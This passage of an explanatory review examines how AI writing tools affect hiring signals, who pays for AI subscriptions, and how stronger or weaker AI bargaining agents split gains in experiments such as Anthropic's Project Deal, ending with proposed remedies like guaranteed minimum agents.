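The results only weakly support Pagan and colleagues' argument that the ranking harms people who can't afford good tools because they are left with models that run on a laptop. Both laptop models were far smaller than the leading server-based ones, and the team acknowledges that the study can't separate the effect of size from the effect of where a model runs. More importantly, someone without a subscription can use a free chatbot, which runs on the company's servers. Running a model at home takes a decent computer and some technical skill, so the people who do it may not be poor.

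When judges saw both the letter and the CV, the three writers they favoured most were GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, all from their companies' cheaper lines.

It is reasonable to give a higher score to a clear letter that addresses the advert if the applicant wrote it, especially for a job that involves writing. But if a model wrote the letter from the applicant's CV, its clarity is mostly evidence about the model. The candidate's experience is the same whichever tool produced the text, so a screener that changes its ranking because of the tool misjudges the candidate.

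Both studies also differ greatly from real hiring. In Pagan and colleagues' test, the researchers, not the candidates, matched CVs to jobs, and no employer interviewed anyone in either study.

### When every application is well written

Real hiring data show that AI-written applications also hurt strong candidates, even those with good tools. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and name a price. Human employers chose among the workers. The researchers used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, from 0 to 18.

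Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a well-tailored proposal was a useful sign of a good worker. Workers who spent longer on a proposal usually wrote a more tailored one, and they were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when the average price was about $149.

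In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, versus 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. By 2024, extra tailoring was worth only about $15 to a worker, and among those hired it no longer predicted a five-star result. The time a worker spent on the proposal still predicted one, but employers can't see how long a worker spent.

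Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing about ability from proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The best workers tended to charge more, so they lost out when employers had little except price to judge by. Nobody has observed these changes in actual hires, and the estimates depend on the model's assumptions. The fall in the value of tailoring, however, was observed.

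Other research suggests that AI does not always make hiring worse. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that giving applicants AI can increase or reduce an employer's mistakes. In two field experiments reported in *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most but did not get them more interviews, because the gains were in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. The applicants used the free ChatGPT 3.5, according to SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, so newer models might have a larger effect.

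### Who has the tools

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), which also uses Freelancer.com's data, comes closest to testing the effect of paid access. The platform's writing tool was available only to members on plans costing at least $8.95 a month. Access raised a worker's chance of getting an employer's reply by 5.2%, but the estimate did not hold up well in further checks. The $8.95 plan also allowed 100 applications a month, compared with 6 for free members, which could easily matter more than the tool.

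After the launch, the link between tailoring and replies weakened by 52%, while the link between a worker's reputation on the platform and replies strengthened by 22%. Cui and colleagues note that this may favour established workers over newcomers. If employers respond by relying more on past work, a newcomer may gain little from a good writing tool.

Few Americans pay for AI themselves. About 3% of households did so in February 2026, according to Bank of America figures reported by Michigan Public (2026). PNC Bank estimated about 2%, many of them upper-income households, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. Card data in Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens* show that in early 2026, about 5% of consumers with incomes of $150,000 or more paid, compared with 2.4% to 3.7% in lower income groups.

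At least 95% of people in the lower income groups don't pay for AI tools, and neither do roughly 95% of those in the highest. If a subscription raised every subscriber's chance of a reply by Cui and colleagues' figure of 5.2%, the highest income group's average advantage over the group least likely to subscribe would be only about 0.1%. The difference could grow if more people subscribe or if the gap between paid and free tools widens.

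Card data don't include AI tools that employers provide. In a survey by Ipsos (2026), 33% of employed people who used AI for work relied on a service their employer paid for or provided, while 50% used their own subscription or no subscription. People who lose their jobs may therefore lose their best writing tool just as they start applying for new ones. Card records also don't show a person's education, or which member of a household uses a subscription. In some countries women face a barrier even before they choose an AI tool, such as the gap in mobile internet use in India described in the first section.

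The gap between people who use chatbots and people who don't is much wider than the gap between those who pay and those who don't. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026. Roughly three quarters of people aged 65 and over and a smaller majority of those aged 50 to 64 never used them, compared with about four in ten or fewer adults under 50. Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, while fewer than a third gave not knowing how as a major reason.

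Pagan and colleagues write that bias based on writing tools targets no legally protected group, but these figures suggest that it could disadvantage older applicants, who are legally protected. If older applicants use AI less, a screener that prefers AI-written résumés as strongly as Xu and colleagues found could favour younger people even without data on age. However, the Pew figures cover all adults, and older job seekers may use chatbots more than retirees do.

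None of these studies shows that unequal access to AI tools has changed hiring rates by income, education or sex. Xu and colleagues, like Pagan and colleagues, varied the tool but had no real applicants. Cui and colleagues compared real workers, but by membership plan rather than background. To show such an effect, researchers would need to know each applicant's background, which tool they used, how the employer screened the applications, and whom it hired.

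## Bargaining between AI agents of unequal strength

An AI agent can act directly for its user, for example by finding a second-hand bicycle, haggling over the price and agreeing to buy it. If the seller also has an agent, two language models settle the price. Whatever one side gains on the price, the other loses, so a person with a weaker model may get a worse deal.

Some companies already use AI agents to bargain. Walmart, for example, negotiates small contracts with thousands of suppliers this way, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). Most evidence on bargaining between unequal agents still comes from experiments.

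### An office market with four copies

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is unusual because the agents traded real belongings. Sixty-nine employees at the company's San Francisco office volunteered in December 2025. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised items, made offers and closed deals in a workplace chat channel, without consulting the employees.

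Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants did not learn which until they had completed a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

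In the two mixed markets, people with Opus made about two more deals than people with Haiku. Because the models were assigned at random, a difference this large is unlikely to come from the people themselves.

Prices are harder to compare, because the agents did not all sell the same things. If Haiku sold the snowboards and Opus the ping-pong balls, Haiku would look like the better seller. Anthropic therefore compared prices for the same item across markets, using the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. It used a regression that accounted for each item's typical price to estimate how much the price changed when Opus replaced Haiku as the seller or as the buyer. On average, Opus earned $2.68 more per item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

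Each of these effects is about an eighth of the average price, which was $20.05. If the effects add together, the same item costs $5.13 more when Opus sells to Haiku than when Haiku sells to Opus.

Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the regression's estimate of the effect of facing a Haiku buyer instead of an Opus one, presumably because the two kinds of deal involved different goods. The regression is also limited because it covers only completed sales. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, the estimate overstates its skill at haggling, though the person selling the item benefits either way.

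### What the participants noticed

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average out near the middle, but Opus users were only 0.2 points more satisfied with their deals on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

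The survey also showed people their results from all four markets and asked them to rank the results. Among the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. At least 20 would have had to choose Opus for a statistically significant difference, so the test could have missed a real preference. In an ordinary market people would have even less chance of noticing a difference, because nobody sees what another agent would have got for them. A few dollars on a $12 item, the median price, are also easy to overlook, though people might notice the same percentage difference in the price of a car.

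An item was also 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell when Opus offered it, though this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

Random assignment makes the comparison between the two models sound within this market, but other markets may differ. The traders were colleagues at an AI company who volunteered and spent money their employer had given them. One told Claude that it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Strangers or businesses might exploit a weak agent more. The experiment also had no group that haggled without agents, so it can't show whether Haiku's users would have done better on their own.

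### Cars, houses and supply contracts

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, used nine AI models to simulate consumer purchases of real electronic goods, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the list price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and only the buyer's agent knew the buyer's budget. To measure the effect of a weak agent, the team started with deals in which a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, played both sides. They then replaced one side with GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen2.5 models, and compared results across the 39 negotiations in which every pairing reached a deal.

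When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, buyers got an average discount of 6% from the list price. Weak buyers got 3% to 5%, and weak sellers gave discounts of 11% to 17%. In dollars, weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than the strong buyer, and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less than the strong seller. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the houses largely determine these dollar differences. The 14% shortfall was GPT-3.5's, and that model was already old when the team tested it.

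Liang and Xu studied a supply contract between two businesses. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. The two agents have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini in 240 negotiations with GPT-5.2 as the seller and another 240 with the roles swapped. The table shows the buyer's share of the two sides' combined profit, including in negotiations where both agents used the same model.

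| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini sells | 52.3% | 41.9% |

The seller made $931 on average when GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, and $680 when GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2. Swapping the roles changed the seller's share of the profit by 17 percentage points. As a seller, GPT-5.2 held out longer before agreeing.

The next table shows the losses from all three experiments as a change in price when one side has the weaker model and the other has the stronger one. The figures for the supply contract are estimates that assume orders averaged 60 units, the quantity that maximizes the two sides' combined profit.

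| What the agents traded | Price a weaker seller received | Price a weaker buyer paid |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' belongings | 13% lower | 12% higher |
| Electronics, vehicles and houses | 7–14% lower | 1–2% higher |
| Supply contract | about 8% lower | about 1% higher |

In both simulations, a weak agent cost sellers much more than buyers. The list price probably explains this for the consumer purchases. A buyer who gets no discount pays only about 6% more than the strong buyer did, whereas a seller can be talked down to the wholesale cost or below. In the office market, which had no list prices, the losses were about equal. Fixed prices in shops may therefore protect consumers with weak agents, while small suppliers who negotiate with large companies have no such protection.

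A small change in price can also mean a large change in profit. The 8% fall in the supply contract's price cost the weaker seller about 23% of its profit, because its production costs stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues and Stanford HAI's article about the study, *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, both describe the 14% as lost profit, but it is the fall in price, so the loss of profit must have been larger.

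Weak agents also exceeded their users' budgets more often. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to pay more than the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1, and the problem was worst when budgets were low. Agents with generous budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts, and some told the seller's agent how much they could spend and then paid more than the list price.

When the models come from different companies, the stronger one doesn't always get more of the profit. Liang and Xu also paired the leading models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the profit as a seller, although it was about as good as the others at finding contracts that made the total profit large. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer.

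### The same model with different instructions

Two people with the same model can also get different results, because each of them has to tell the agent what to do. Imas, Lee and Misra tested this in *Agentic Interactions* (2026) by asking participants to write instructions for agents that would bargain over a used Toyota Camry, both as buyer and as seller. Without a deal, the seller would trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so a deal left $4,000 to divide. Participants could rehearse their instructions as often as they liked and earned a bigger bonus if their agents gained more. This gave everyone the same goal, so differences in taste or need should not have affected the results.

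The agents' results varied at least as widely as those of people who bargained directly. The text of the instructions, converted into lists of numbers, accounted for 63% of the variation, and the writers' personal characteristics for about 17%. Gender and personality helped predict how well someone's agent did, even though the agents had no information about either. Some of these patterns were reversed among people who bargained directly. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own aims "machine fluency", and suggest that it may become a new source of inequality.

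The 17% covers all the measured characteristics together, so gender alone presumably explains less. Most of what made instructions work well or badly was not tied to the measured traits, which is mildly encouraging because people can copy good instructions much more easily than they can change their personality. In the earlier tests of non-native English, unclear requests also got worse answers, so some people may be at a disadvantage with both chatbots and agents.

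Project Deal's results seem to conflict with this. Some employees had given instructions to bargain hard, such as "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Items from these sellers sold for about $6 more, but the sellers had also asked for about $26 more at the start. After adjusting for the higher asking prices, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on selling prices. Such instructions also did not significantly change the chance of a sale or the price buyers paid. Anthropic concluded that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions.

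The data are too imprecise to support that conclusion. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more than others, with a p-value of 0.778, which implies a margin of error of nearly plus or minus $4. Aggressive instructions could actually have saved buyers $3 an item, more than they gained from having Opus. Anthropic also did not assign the aggressive instructions at random.

The two experiments also tested different things. Anthropic compared instructions only by whether they were aggressive, which may be a poor guide to their quality. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) describes a 2025 online competition in which participants wrote instructions for agents that held more than 180,000 negotiations. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse. Anthropic's participants also didn't write their agents' instructions from scratch, because Claude interviewed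 them for the information. That may have evened out differences in machine fluency, but nobody has tested this.

Other instructions can have a large effect. Liang and Xu told both agents how much a delay would cost each side. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini bargained, the buyer's share of the profit averaged about 67% if delay was costly for the seller and about 26% if it was costly for the buyer. That difference, about 40 percentage points, is more than twice the effect of swapping the models. Users can't count on such a large effect in practice, because the other side's agent usually won't know or believe how patient their agent is.

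### Benefits for people who don't use an agent

An agent does not have to make the other side worse off. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which three players trade coloured chips. Each colour is worth a different amount to each player, so a good trade can benefit both sides. The 243 participants played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "advisor" suggested a move, a "coach" commented on the player's own plan, and a "delegate" made the move itself. Players could decline the help at any turn.

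With the delegate available, groups achieved about 62% of the highest possible gain, compared with 54% for groups in an earlier experiment without AI. The advisor and the coach made little difference. Players who never used the delegate to make an offer received 48.8% of its benefit, although by the study's averages they were only about a third of the players. The average non-user therefore gained more than the average user.

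This is probably because people tended to propose cautious one-for-one chip swaps, while the delegate proposed larger, uneven trades that were worth more to the player who received the offer. That player might not have been using AI.

The evidence for this benefit is tentative. The non-users' gain was not statistically significant once the team corrected for testing several kinds of help. Players also chose whether to use the delegate, so the non-users may have been better at the game. Because everyone had access to the same model, the experiment does not show what happens when one player's agent is stronger than another's.

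The results are compatible with those from the office market because agents can increase the number of worthwhile trades, which helps both sides, and still divide the gains from each trade unequally. Whether a non-user benefits depends on which effect is larger. When two sides have already agreed to trade and only the price is open, a better agent on one side can only hurt the other.

Players often declined the help. They let the delegate make an offer in 49% of the turns when they could, and let it respond to an offer in 26%. When asked which kind of help they would choose for another game, 44% picked the advisor, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none. Some of this last group said they did not trust AI. The researchers deliberately did not tell players that the model was better at the game than people were, so some of this caution was reasonable.

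### The argument about agentic inequality

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Inequality* that such differences could become a new kind of social divide. People may differ in whether they can use an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run at once. A better tool, such as a faster computer, mainly helps its owner work, whereas an agent can take over whole tasks and compete directly with other people's agents. Someone who can afford a hundred agents has something more like a staff than a tool. Sharp and colleagues add that people with few other sources of help may depend most on their agents, and so suffer most when those agents work badly.

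The bargaining experiments support the part of this argument about quality, but they did not test quantity, because each person or company had only one agent. Sharp and colleagues cite other research in which several agents did better than one on complex tasks, but the extra benefit can shrink quickly when the agents are alike. There is also little evidence yet that richer people have better bargaining agents, and few households pay for AI at all, as described in the previous section. The larger difference at present may be between consumers and companies.

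The main reply is that agents could give ordinary people some of the help with bargaining that wealthy people already have. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now serve mainly the wealthy. An agent could compare prices, cancel subscriptions or challenge unfair charges for everyone else. Sharp and colleagues agree that this is possible, and add that agents could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who now miss out on them.

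This reply compares having a weak agent with having no agent. Haiku's users did worse than people with Opus, but they may still have done better than they would have without an agent, especially if they would never have sold the bike themselves. The chip-trading game offers some support, since groups with access to the delegate did better than groups without AI. A more direct test would randomly assign people no agent, a weak one or a strong one, and compare their results in the same market.

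### Possible remedies

Pattison and colleagues want the law to presume that people may send an agent wherever they are entitled to go themselves. Amazon and other platforms restrict automated access in their terms of service, and a preliminary ruling in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity suggests that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. If platforms can block agents, even a free, capable agent can't compare their prices. But a right of access would also help people with strong agents, so it would not by itself narrow the gap.

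Another proposal, which Sharp and colleagues call "universal basic agency", is to guarantee everyone an agent that meets a minimum standard. A government could provide the agent itself or subsidise private ones. Liang and Xu's results suggest where the minimum might lie. Their weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. An agent from the middle group would avoid nearly all of the worst mistakes, but it would still lose to a stronger agent, since GPT-5-mini belongs to that group. A few lines of ordinary code can also prevent some mistakes without a better model, by rejecting any deal above the user's budget.

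A guaranteed agent also helps only people who use it, and players in the chip-trading game often declined a free one they could use with one click. Many might accept an agent that suggests an offer and lets them decide, though the advisor in that game brought almost no measurable gain. Sharp and colleagues warn that a government relying on a single provider could weaken competition and make people dependent on one company.

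A marketplace could instead give both sides equally good agents. Zhu and colleagues treat a negotiation between two copies of the same model as the fair baseline, and Anthropic's all-Opus markets worked this way. But two copies of the same model do not always divide the gains equally. In Liang and Xu's supply contract, the buyer got 38% of the profit when GPT-5.2 negotiated for both sides, 54% with Gemini 3 Pro and 91% with Qwen3-Max. This would matter less among colleagues who both buy and sell, because a model that gets buyers a larger share would help each of them on some deals and hurt them on others. For a shopper who only buys or a supplier who only sells, the effect would always go in the same direction. Matching the models would not remove differences in machine fluency either, though a marketplace could also offer everyone the same tested instructions.

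Jiaxin Pei, one of Zhu's co-authors, told Stanford HAI that it would help if companies were more open about their use of AI. People might need to be told, because the fairness ratings in Project Deal suggest that those with the weaker model did not notice they were getting worse prices. Showing shoppers what others recently paid for the same item would be more useful than naming the other side's model, which would mean little to most of them. With recent prices, they could spot a bad price whichever agent had agreed to it.
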